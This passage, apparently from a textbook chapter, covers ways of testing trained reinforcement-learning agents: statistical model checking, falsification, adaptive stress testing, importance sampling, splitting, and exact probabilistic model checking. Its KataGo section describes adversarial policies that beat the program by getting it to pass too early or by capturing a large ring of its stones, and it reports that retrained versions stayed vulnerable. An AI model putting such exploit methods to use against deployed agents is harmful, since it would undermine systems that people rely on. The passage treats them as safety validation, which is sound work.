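Testing whole runs also catches problems that a count of correct decisions misses. If a network picks the right action 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, only about 37% of its 100-step runs are free of mistakes, and the harm a mistake does depends on where it occurs. For this reason, Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) used statistical model checking in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*. They trained networks to imitate a slow but strong search program on two games, Pac-Man and Frozen Lake, the second of which has a robot cross slippery ice with holes in it. While sampled runs showed a network doing worse than the search program,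 they collected more training examples from situations where the two chose differently.

### The Racetrack studies

"Deep Statistical Model Checking" applies its method to three Racetrack maps, using small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The experiments use the slippery version of the game with a 20% failure rate, a step limit of 10,000, and the error settings ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. For each network, the paper estimates the goal or crash probability of a car starting at rest in every cell of the map, and colours each cell accordingly.

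On the smallest map, the best network's crash probability was below 0.1 from most cells. On the other two maps it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the track, and it generally rose with distance from the goal line. These heat maps cover only cars that start from rest, so they don't show what the network would do if it entered the same cell at full speed on a bad trajectory.

The developers then stress-tested a network by raising the failure rate of velocity changes from 20%, the level in training, to 50%. They used a model checker to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve, and compared the network's probability with it. The network matched the optimum only near the goal line and fell well short of it elsewhere. Even the optimal policy sometimes crashes on a road this slippery, so the comparison shows how much of the network's failure rate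 was avoidable. Simulation alone would have given only the overall failure rate.

Longer training can make an agent worse in some places. On the largest map, the average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, and the goal probability rose over most of the track. But in one area near the start, the goal probability dropped below 0.25. An engineer who chose the network with the highest average return would have chosen the 90,000-episode one despite this drop.

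On the ring-shaped map, performance depended heavily on where the network started in training. A network that always began on the start line happened to find its first route to the goal through the bottom half of the ring, kept to that route, and never learned to drive in the top half. This failure did not show in the learning curves. Networks that began each episode at a random point did much better. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* reports that researchers later made the check part of training. They paused at intervals to find the regions where the network was weak, then gave those regions priority in the episodes that followed.

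The number of runs the tool needed depended on how well trained the network was. Networks with little training crashed nearly every time and those with a lot nearly always reached the goal, so both needed fewer runs. Half-trained networks needed the most, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), is largest when p is one half. For a margin of 0.01, a goal probability of 0.5 takes roughly 9,600 runs, 0.95 takes about 1,800 and 0.99 about 400. This pattern appears only with a method that adapts to the results, since Hoeffding's formula gives 18,445 runs whatever the probability. According to Budde and colleagues, the default in earlier versions of the tool was an adaptive method that seems to keep to its stated error rate in practice, though nobody has fully proved that it does.

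The size of the model mattered much less. The developers split each cell of the largest map into smaller ones until the MDP had almost 150 million states, and the number of runs per start cell barely changed. Each run took longer, so the time per start cell grew roughly in line with the size of the map. A single estimate didn't take much processing time, but testing every cell brought the scaling study's total to 158,377 hours.

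### Training return against goal probability

MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, lets engineers train an agent on a formal model and then check it on the same model by deep statistical model checking. Its developers saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after every 1,000 training episodes and estimated each checkpoint's probability of reaching the goal.

On Racetrack, the return levelled off and stayed fairly steady, which engineers commonly take as a sign that training has finished. But the checkpoints' goal probabilities kept swinging. Some checkpoints were close to optimal, while others reached the goal in only about 20% of runs. The same thing happened on a second task, in which a car crosses a city with traffic lights, but the swings were small and most checkpoints were near the optimum. Training failed on two further tasks, where the agents reached the goal during training but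 the networks did not generalise.

| Task | Best checkpoint (estimate) | Optimum (model checker) |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 97.30% | 99.99% |
| City driving | 86.57% | 86.45% |

The Racetrack network is worse than the optimum, because the gap of 2.69 points is larger than the margin of one point. In the city, the network's estimated goal probability is 86.57%, only 0.12 points above the optimum of 86.45%. No policy can exceed the optimum, so the difference is due to sampling error. Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint also makes an overestimate more likely, unless the reported figure comes from fresh runs.

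### Errors that more runs don't fix

Picking a winner in this way can overestimate its goal probability by several percentage points. Suppose 90 checkpoints all have a true goal probability of 90%, and a tester tries each one on 100 runs. There is about an even chance that the best of them succeeds in 97 or more, purely by luck. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of runs and estimating its goal probability on a new set. Alternatively, the tester can divide the allowed error probability δ among all the candidates. With 90 candidates and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula then gives 40,944 runs for each, so retesting only the winner takes far fewer runs in total.

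In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025), D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues search for good policies by sampling them at random. A 32-bit number represents each policy. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a repeatable way, turns that number and the current state into an action. The researchers test each policy against several objectives at once, such as getting the most use out of a satellite without draining its battery, and divide the allowed error among the confidence intervals so that all of them hold simultaneously. This gives a sound lower limit on what is achievable, but no upper limit after a finite number of samples, because a better policy may be among those they never drew.

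A second error is to treat runs as independent when they aren't. Suppose an agent always fails on 10% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. A tester draws 20 tasks and tries each one 30 times. There is a 12% chance that the sample contains none of the bad tasks, in which case all 600 runs succeed. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.5%, when it is actually 10%. For this agent, the tester has only 20 independent observations. The same error occurs when a tester starts 512 parallel copies of the simulator from the same random seed and counts the identical runs separately.

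Published evaluations are often hard to use for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results in AI developers' own reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's figure counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge. None of these counts can be used directly in the formulas above. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to use, because it might mean none out of ten or one in 300 rounded down.

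Averages can also mislead, as the largest Racetrack map showed, and more runs don't help if the tester keeps only the average. The racing car must meet its requirement from every cell of the start line, so each cell needs its own estimate, and all the estimates have to hold at once. With ten start cells, each estimate gets a tenth of the allowed error probability. By Hoeffding's formula, a margin of one percentage point then takes 29,958 runs per cell, or about 300,000 in total. An average over the same ten cells would need 18,445 runs in total.

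## Searching for failures that random runs miss

If the racing car finishes 3,000 sampled runs without a crash, the rule of three implies that its crash probability is probably below 0.1%, but only under the conditions the tester sampled from. A crash that needs six failed velocity changes in a row at one bend may be too rare to turn up in 3,000 runs. An opponent who finds a way to provoke a failure will use it every time, so that failure has no fixed probability.

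Directed simulation methods search for failures that random runs miss. The tester keeps the agent fixed and varies the disturbances, meaning anything in the environment that can affect a run, such as wind, sensor noise or which velocity changes fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* separates three tasks: finding any failing run, finding the most likely failing run, and estimating the total probability of failure. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues due in November 2026, covers such methods in one framework.

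### Falsification

Falsification scores each run by a margin, which researchers call robustness. The margin is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if the run violates it, and the search looks for disturbances that make the margin as low as possible. A pass-or-fail score would give the search little guidance, because a car that barely misses a wall would score the same as one that stays in the middle of the road.

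The margin follows the structure of the formula:

- "Always" takes the smallest value over the run. If the car's clearance from the nearest wall is 4, 2, 1 and then 3 cells, the margin for "never crashes" is 1.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over the run.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.
- For "a until b", the tester computes a value for each step: the smaller of b's margin at that step and a's smallest margin at any earlier step. The result is the largest of these values.

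Differences in scale between variables can mislead the search. Aviation engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The margin at any moment is the larger of the amounts by which the two distances exceed these limits. At 700 feet horizontally and 250 vertically, the excesses are 200 and 150, so the margin is 200. If a gust cuts the vertical distance to 110 feet, the margin is still 200, so it doesn't show that the aircraft are closer to a near collision. Dividing each excess by its own limit solves the problem here, since the margin then falls from 1.5 to 0.4. According to the survey, such scaling requires the range of each variable, which testers may not know in advance.

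The tester simulates a run, computes its margin, uses an optimiser to choose the next disturbances, and repeats. Mazouni and colleagues describe two common kinds of optimiser. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the margins seen so far, then tests the environment with the worst predicted result. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of test cases, combines and mutates them, and retains the most promising ones.

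Falsification returns a failing run that engineers can replay, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure. The run may be very unlikely, or impossible for any agent to survive, as when an oncoming car swerves into the agent's lane at the last moment. Some testers therefore penalise disturbances that break traffic laws.

A search that finds no failure shows only that this optimiser, with these starting points, found none in that many runs. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the optimiser chose each run based on the earlier ones. It may have settled on a near miss at one bend while the real failure was at another. According to the survey, testers deem a system safe when they find no failure after "adequate exploration", but a positive margin in every run doesn't show that the exploration was adequate.

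### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely failing run. It treats the search as a separate Markov decision process, in which a second agent chooses the disturbances and learns, through reinforcement learning, to make the tested system fail. At each step, the second agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable one.

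On the slippery Racetrack, a particular run in which three of ten attempted velocity changes fail has a probability of 0.2³ × 0.8⁷, or about 0.0017. If five fail, the probability is about 0.0001. If both runs end in a crash, the second agent receives a reward of about −6.4 for the first and −9.2 for the second, so it learns to prefer the more probable crash.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it at the time, and it has since become the next international standard. The simulator modeled the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots, and much of its internal state was hidden. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains how the second agent could work without seeing that state, by choosing the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. The same seeds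 reproduce the same run, so a search program could return to a promising sequence and try different continuations.

The team tested ACAS X prototypes in encounters between two and three aircraft and looked for the most likely near mid-air collisions. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to find encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. This comparison helps developers find where a new version is worse, even if it is better overall. The team reported the results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to improve the design and assess its risks.

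The method returns a failing run and its probability under the disturbance model. That probability can be far below the system's total failure probability. If 1,000 different runs end in a collision and each has a probability of one in a million, the total is one in 1,000. A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. The tree search that Lee and colleagues used is certain to find the best answer only as the number of iterations approaches infinity, so even when it finds a failure, a more likely one may exist.

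### Importance sampling

A tester who needs the total failure probability can make failures common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the real probability of the disturbances x, and Q(x) their probability in the altered simulation. F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs drawn from Q, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

The ratio P/Q is the run's weight. It reduces the influence of failures that the altered simulation produces too often. The estimate is correct on average if every failing run can occur under Q.

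Suppose the car crashes only if six particular braking attempts all fail. The probability is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064, so ordinary simulation would produce about one crash in 15,600 runs. The tester raises the failure rate of those six attempts from 0.2 to 0.7, and the car now crashes in about 11.8% of runs. The tester then weights each crash by (0.2/0.7)⁶, or about 0.000544. If 118 of 1,000 runs crash, the estimate is 118 × 0.000544 / 1,000, or about 0.000064, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need roughly two million runs to match that precision.

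The ideal sampling distribution Q would produce only failing runs, in proportion to their real probabilities. Each run's weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to estimate it. But Vazquez (2011), in *Extreme events modeling III*, points out that nobody can construct a good Q before running any simulations, because the set of failures is small and unknown. Testers therefore adapt Q as results come in.

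A poor choice of Q can produce an estimate that looks precise but is badly wrong. Suppose that when all six braking attempts succeed, the car takes a narrower line and then crashes if four failures in a row follow. This second kind of crash has a real probability of 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.00042, so it is more common than the first. But the six attempts rarely all succeed in the altered simulation, so 1,000 runs have only about a 0.1% chance of including such a crash. The tester would almost certainly report 0.000064, when the true total is 0.00048. If the sample did include one such crash, its weight of 360 would raise the estimate to about 36%.

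The tester also needs these weights to interpret a sample without failures. After 1,000 clean runs, the rule of three puts the failure probability in the altered simulation below 0.3%. Multiplying that limit by the largest possible weight gives a bound on the real probability. In this example the largest weight is 360, so the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

The best-known use of this idea is in road traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the vehicles around an automated car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted the results to recover the crash rate in normal traffic. Most driving is uneventful and doesn't help the surrounding vehicles learn about danger, so they removed the uneventful states from the training data. They tested a real automated car on test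 tracks among simulated traffic, and reported that their method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argued that the scarcity of dangerous moments makes automated cars harder to train as well as to test.

### Splitting

Splitting leaves the disturbance probabilities alone and makes copies of the runs that come close to failing. It dates back to work by Kahn and Harris in particle physics. The tester defines a series of levels between normal operation and failure, such as coming within five cells of a wall at full speed, then within three, then within one, then crashing. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next:

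p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose each of these probabilities is 0.1, so that the car crashes in one run in 10,000. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 of them reach the first level. The simulator saves the state of each of these runs when it reaches the level, then starts ten copies from that state with new random numbers. About 100 of the new runs reach the second level, and the tester repeats the procedure until some runs crash. This takes about 4,000 runs, most of them shortened. The standard error is about 19% of the estimate if the runs are independent, but the real error is somewhat larger because copies of the same run share a history. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 runs for a standard error of 19%.

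The tester gets both a probability and a set of failing runs. The simulator must save and restore its state, and the continuation must be random. On a dry road, with a policy that doesn't randomise, all ten copies would repeat the original run. The levels must also mark progress towards the failure. If the network sometimes picks an absurd action at low speed and crashes the car without first bringing it near a wall at full speed, the copies will rarely include such a crash.

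If no run gets past the third level, the estimated crash probability is zero. The tester can still report that runs reached that level with probability about 0.001 and that none of the 1,000 restarts from it ended in a crash. A crash by another route remains possible.

### KataGo and its trained opponents

These methods need a model of how likely each disturbance is, or at least of what may vary. In a game, the disturbances are the opponent's moves, and an opponent can learn to choose the moves the agent handles worst. The Go program KataGo, for example, is superhuman on average but reliably loses to an opponent trained against it.

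Go is a board game in which players place stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo plays it by combining a neural network, trained by playing against itself, with a search through possible continuations. How well it plays depends partly on the amount of search per move, counted in "visits". Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that, with 4,096 visits per move, the version they attacked was already much stronger than the best humans.

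"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes adversaries trained solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program. They could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

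The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. Training this cyclic attack used 14% as much compute as training KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs.

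People can use the attack too. After studying the adversary's games, a Go expert on the team won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone advantage when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

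In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding games that started from cyclic positions to the program's training. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. Replaying the old attack therefore did not reveal that the program was still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues found this by training the adversary further against the repaired program, after which it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

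Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The second was to train a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant points on the board. They tried this because a likely cause of the weakness had seemed to be KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step.

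| Defending program | Visits per move | Win rate of an adversary trained for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
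| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 84%. Still, no defence reduced the losses to an acceptable level for a superhuman player facing such a weak opponent. The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack, and each program learned to beat a fixed adversary with fairly little compute.

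The nine-round program also shows that a failed search for weaknesses can be misleading. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of that program's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round, which had used 26% of the program's compute, won 42% even at 65,536 visits, so the first adversary's low win rate at 4,096 did not show that more visits would solve the problem.

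Another architecture, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, did better against the old attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) played 720 games against the cyclic adversary from openings that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, the step that defeated the earlier defences.

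Researchers have since seen the same pattern outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found a different weak point. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method for games with several agents that searches directly for situations in which the tested policy does badly, without training an attacker.

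### Choosing a method and recording the search

The choice depends on what the assessor wants to know and what the simulator allows.

| What the assessor wants | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Any failing run, for debugging | Falsification | A numerical margin |
| The most plausible failing run | Adaptive stress testing | Disturbance probabilities, and control of the disturbances or the random seeds |
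| The failure probability, when the tester roughly knows where failures occur | Importance sampling | Disturbance probabilities that the tester can change and compute |
| The failure probability, when runs approach failure gradually | Splitting | A simulator that can save and restore its state, and randomness in the runs |
| What a determined opponent could do | A trained adversary | Many games or queries against the agent |

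Assessors can also combine falsification with importance sampling. Falsification can find a dangerous bend, for example, and importance sampling can then estimate how often the car crashes there. But assessors must keep directed runs out of the ordinary success rate. If 40 of 1,000 falsification runs end in a crash, that doesn't mean the car has a 4% crash rate, because the optimiser steered the runs towards crashes.

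Whether or not the search finds a failure, the record should let a reader judge how hard the assessor looked. It should give the search method and its settings, the disturbances it could vary and their ranges, the number of runs and restarts, and the smallest margin or highest level reached. For a trained adversary, it should also state what access the adversary had to the agent and how much compute it used, preferably as a share of the agent's own training compute. Others can then check and try to beat a result such as "An adversary with 5% of the agent's training compute won 4% of games."

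A search that finds no failures is more informative if the assessor has shown that it can find one. The assessor can test this by planting a fault, for instance by making the network accelerate at one rarely visited bend, and running the same search on the faulty version. If the search misses that crash, finding no crashes in the original network is weak evidence that the network is safe. For the racing car, the assessor might record that Bayesian optimisation over the start cell and the failed velocity changes found no crash in 20,000 runs from ten random starting points, that the smallest clearance was one cell, and that the same search found the planted fault after 300 runs. If the engineers later retrain the network, the assessor should repeat the whole search and train any adversary afresh.

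## Model checking a trained agent

A search that finds no crash doesn't prove that none exists. Probabilistic model checking can settle the question for a formal model, because it computes the probability that a property holds across every run the model allows, including runs too rare to show up in a sample. This requires a complete description of the environment, and the resulting model has to fit in a computer's memory.

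### From the network to a Markov chain

COOL-MC, the tool from the sepsis study, connects trained networks to Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models. For the racing car, an assessor would work in this order:

1. Write the environment as an MDP, usually in a language called PRISM. The file lists variables with finite ranges, such as position and velocity, and rules for when each action is available and how probable each outcome is. Under one such rule, braking at velocity 2 lowers it to 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing.
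2. Label the states that matter, here *crashed* and *goal*.
3. Ask the network for its action in the start state, and add only the states that this action can lead to. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear. The result is the Markov chain of this agent in this environment.
4. State the property, such as P≥0.95 [ ¬crashed U goal ].
5. Let Storm compute the probability.

Model checking runs the network once for each reachable state, whereas simulation runs it at every step of every run. Step 3 can leave out a large part of the environment. Gross and colleagues trained a taxi agent in an MDP with 8,576 states, of which only 252 were reachable under its policy. The list of reachable states can also be used to study the network itself. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) fed the reachable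 states back into the network to see which neurons tend to be active together when a safety property holds.

For a policy that picks actions at random, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is a weighted sum over the actions:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T is the MDP's transition probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* gives a small example. The action "up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, and the policy picks "up" in A with probability 0.3. No other action the policy uses in A leads to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

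The policy must be memoryless and the states discrete because step 3 queries the network once per state. If the network remembers earlier observations, its action depends on how the agent reached a state, so one query per state is not enough. If positions are continuous, there are infinitely many states to query.

The assessor should also know what the tool does when the network picks an unavailable action. Deep statistical model checking counts such a run as a failure. COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, so renaming the actions could change the result.

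### Solving for the probability

Suppose a car is at rest before a bend, on a road where each attempt to change velocity fails with probability 0.2. The network's choices produce a chain with three undecided states:

- *Rest*: the car tries to accelerate. If this works it reaches the bend, and otherwise it stays where it is.
- *Bend*: the car tries to turn. If this works it reaches the goal, and otherwise it runs wide.
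- *Wide*: the car tries to brake. If this works it is back at rest before the bend, and otherwise it crashes.

Let x be the probability of reaching the goal from each state. It is 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash, and each of the other states gives one equation:

x(rest) = 0.8 × x(bend) + 0.2 × x(rest)

x(bend) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × x(wide)

x(wide) = 0.8 × x(rest) + 0.2 × 0

The first equation simplifies to x(rest) = x(bend). Substituting the third into the second gives x(bend) = 0.8 + 0.16 × x(bend), so x(bend) = 0.8/0.84, or about 0.952. From *wide* the probability is about 0.762. The three equations cover all the car's runs, which nobody could list because the car can go round this loop any number of times.

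The agent meets the requirement of 0.95 by less than a quarter of a percentage point. By Hoeffding's formula, a tester would need about 325,000 simulated runs for a margin of error that small.

Before solving the equations, the checker finds the states from which the goal is unreachable and sets their probability to zero. Without this step, a car that circles forever would produce the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

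Models with millions of states need millions of equations, which Storm usually solves iteratively. It starts with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its possible next states. After 100 rounds, each value is the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps, so Storm can stop there if the question has a 100-step limit. Without a limit, it continues until the values barely change, which leaves a small numerical error. If the values rise very slowly, Storm can stop too early, so it also offers slower methods that bound the error.

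If a bound such as "crashes with probability at most 0.01" fails, the evidence is a set of crashing paths whose probabilities add up to more than 0.01, rather than a single bad run.

### The best that any policy could do

The assessor can skip the network and give Storm the whole MDP. Each state then has several possible actions, and the equation takes the best of them:

x(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) × x(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′

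Suppose the car in *wide* could also steer, which takes it to the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a crash. Steering is better than braking there (0.8 against 0.762), so the highest achievable goal probability from rest is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, close to the trained agent's 0.952. Minimizing over policies instead of maximizing gives the lowest goal probability that any policy could have.

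*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* compares three calculations on simplified games. In the first, the network always takes its most likely action. In the second, it picks actions at random with the probabilities its policy assigns. The third doesn't fix a policy.

| Game and property | Most likely action only | Actual policy | Best case for the property over all policies |
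|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: a collision happens | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

In Freeway, some policy always gets the chicken across, so the trained agent's 30% failure rate is avoidable. For the two collision properties, a maximum probability of 1 means only that some policy is certain to collide. The assessor would need the minimum collision probability across policies to judge how much of the agent's 0.84 probability was avoidable.

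Assuming that an agent always takes its most likely action can hide failures. In the Crazy Climber row, the agent never collides under this assumption, but the agent as trained is certain to collide eventually. That doesn't necessarily make it a terrible player, because the property has no time limit. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of colliding at each step has about a 10% chance of colliding within 100 steps, but a 100% chance if the game never ends.

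Querying the network takes most of the time. Avoidance takes 1,325 seconds with the network and two without it, although both models have the same number of states.

A model checker can also guide an agent's development. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models directly write the weights of small policy networks from a task description, then checked each network with Storm. In all 18 runs, on three environments, the first network reached the highest probability any policy could achieve. The tasks were small, but the result has no margin of error.

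### State explosion

The number of states in a model is roughly the product of the number of values each variable can take. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states. At eight bytes per number, storing one probability per state would take 80 gigabytes, and the transitions would take far more. An eleventh such variable would multiply the number of states by ten. This growth, called state explosion, is the main limit on model checking.

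Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 when they used COOL-MC on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. In their collision benchmark, an agent and two obstacles move on a square grid.

| Benchmark | States in the MDP | States in the agent's chain | Time to build the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | solved |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | about 5 s | solved |
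| James Bond, an Atari game | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 min | solved |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 min | solved |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 min | solved |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 min | failed |

Three objects with two coordinates each give six variables, so the chain has 10⁶ states on the smallest of these grids and 12⁶ on the largest. A third obstacle would raise the first number to 10⁸.

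Fixing the policy removes few states here but many transitions. The full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid has 118.6 million transitions and did not fit in the laptop's memory, while the agent's chain has 29.3 million and did. The researchers could therefore verify their agent on this grid but could not compute how close it came to the best possible policy.

One response is abstraction, which merges states that differ only in ways that don't matter for the property. If the racing car's fuel never affects its driving, the assessor can leave the fuel level out of the model without changing the result. Usually, though, the merged states behave somewhat differently, and the assessor has to make sure that the simplification can only cause false alarms, not hide real violations.

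Another response is bounded search, which examines every run up to some number of steps. It is good at finding crashes that happen within a few steps. A search that finds no crash in 50 steps proves that the model has none in that span, but the car may still crash at step 51.

### Over-approximation and false alarms

An over-approximation is a simplified model that contains every behaviour of the original and possibly more. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a small slippery world to explain how to build one. An agent moves around a square with a pit in the middle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Positions are continuous, so the researchers divide the square into cells and compute one probability of falling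 into the pit for each cell.

A cell contains many positions, and the network may go up from some of them and right from others. The calculation assumes that the agent could take either action anywhere in the cell, and uses the more dangerous one. A move from different points of the cell can also end in different neighbouring cells, and the calculation again picks the most dangerous:

P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ × (the largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach)

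Suppose the most dangerous cell the agent can reach by moving right has a probability of 0.5, and those in the other three directions have 0.1. Going up then gives 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14, and going right gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. The cell is assigned the higher value, 0.38, even if the network selects right only in a thin strip along one edge.

The true probability can't be higher than the computed one. If the specification requires a probability of at most 0.4, the cell passes and so does the real agent. If it requires at most 0.2, the proof fails, but the agent may still be safe. The worst case may combine a move the network makes only at the top of the cell with a landing point the agent can reach only from the bottom, and no real run does both.

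To check whether a dangerous run is a real counterexample, the assessor can try to reproduce it with the actual network. If the network fails too, the counterexample is real. If it doesn't, the assessor splits the cells involved into smaller ones and repeats the calculation. Splitting every cell instead would bring back state explosion. Katz and colleagues automate some of the splitting by choosing cells in which the network could take more than one action, so most of the small cells lie along the boundaries between actions.

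### Verifying the network itself

The calculation for a cell depends on knowing which actions the network could take anywhere in it. Neural-network verification computes bounds on the network's outputs for a whole region of inputs, whereas testing some points in the cell could miss actions the network takes between them.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Most networks in this field use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If a neuron computes ReLU(2x − y), with x and y both between 0 and 1, then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The next layer takes these bounds as its inputs, and the process repeats until the output layer.

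Interval bounds are safe but often loose. Suppose two neurons each output the same input x, which is between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval bounds give −1 to 1 because they ignore the fact that the two numbers are equal. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half narrows the bounds to ±0.5. Stronger tools track how neurons depend on the inputs and split only where necessary.

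*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of a yearly competition between such tools. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers had to change how they check counterexamples because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the conditions exactly. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may still not hold for the running program, which rounds numbers, if the result is very close to the limit.

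These tools check single decisions rather than whole runs. A network that makes correct decisions more often isn't always safer. In one experiment, Gross had a language model edit a network until it agreed with 98.4% of a set of optimal actions, but the edits broke a safety requirement to keep fuel in reserve. The checker reported the failure, and one more round of edits fixed it.

### ACAS Xu in open loop

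ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Its designers solved an MDP to find the best advice for each situation, but the resulting table was too large for the memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate an early version of the table. The networks take up about a thousandth of the space.

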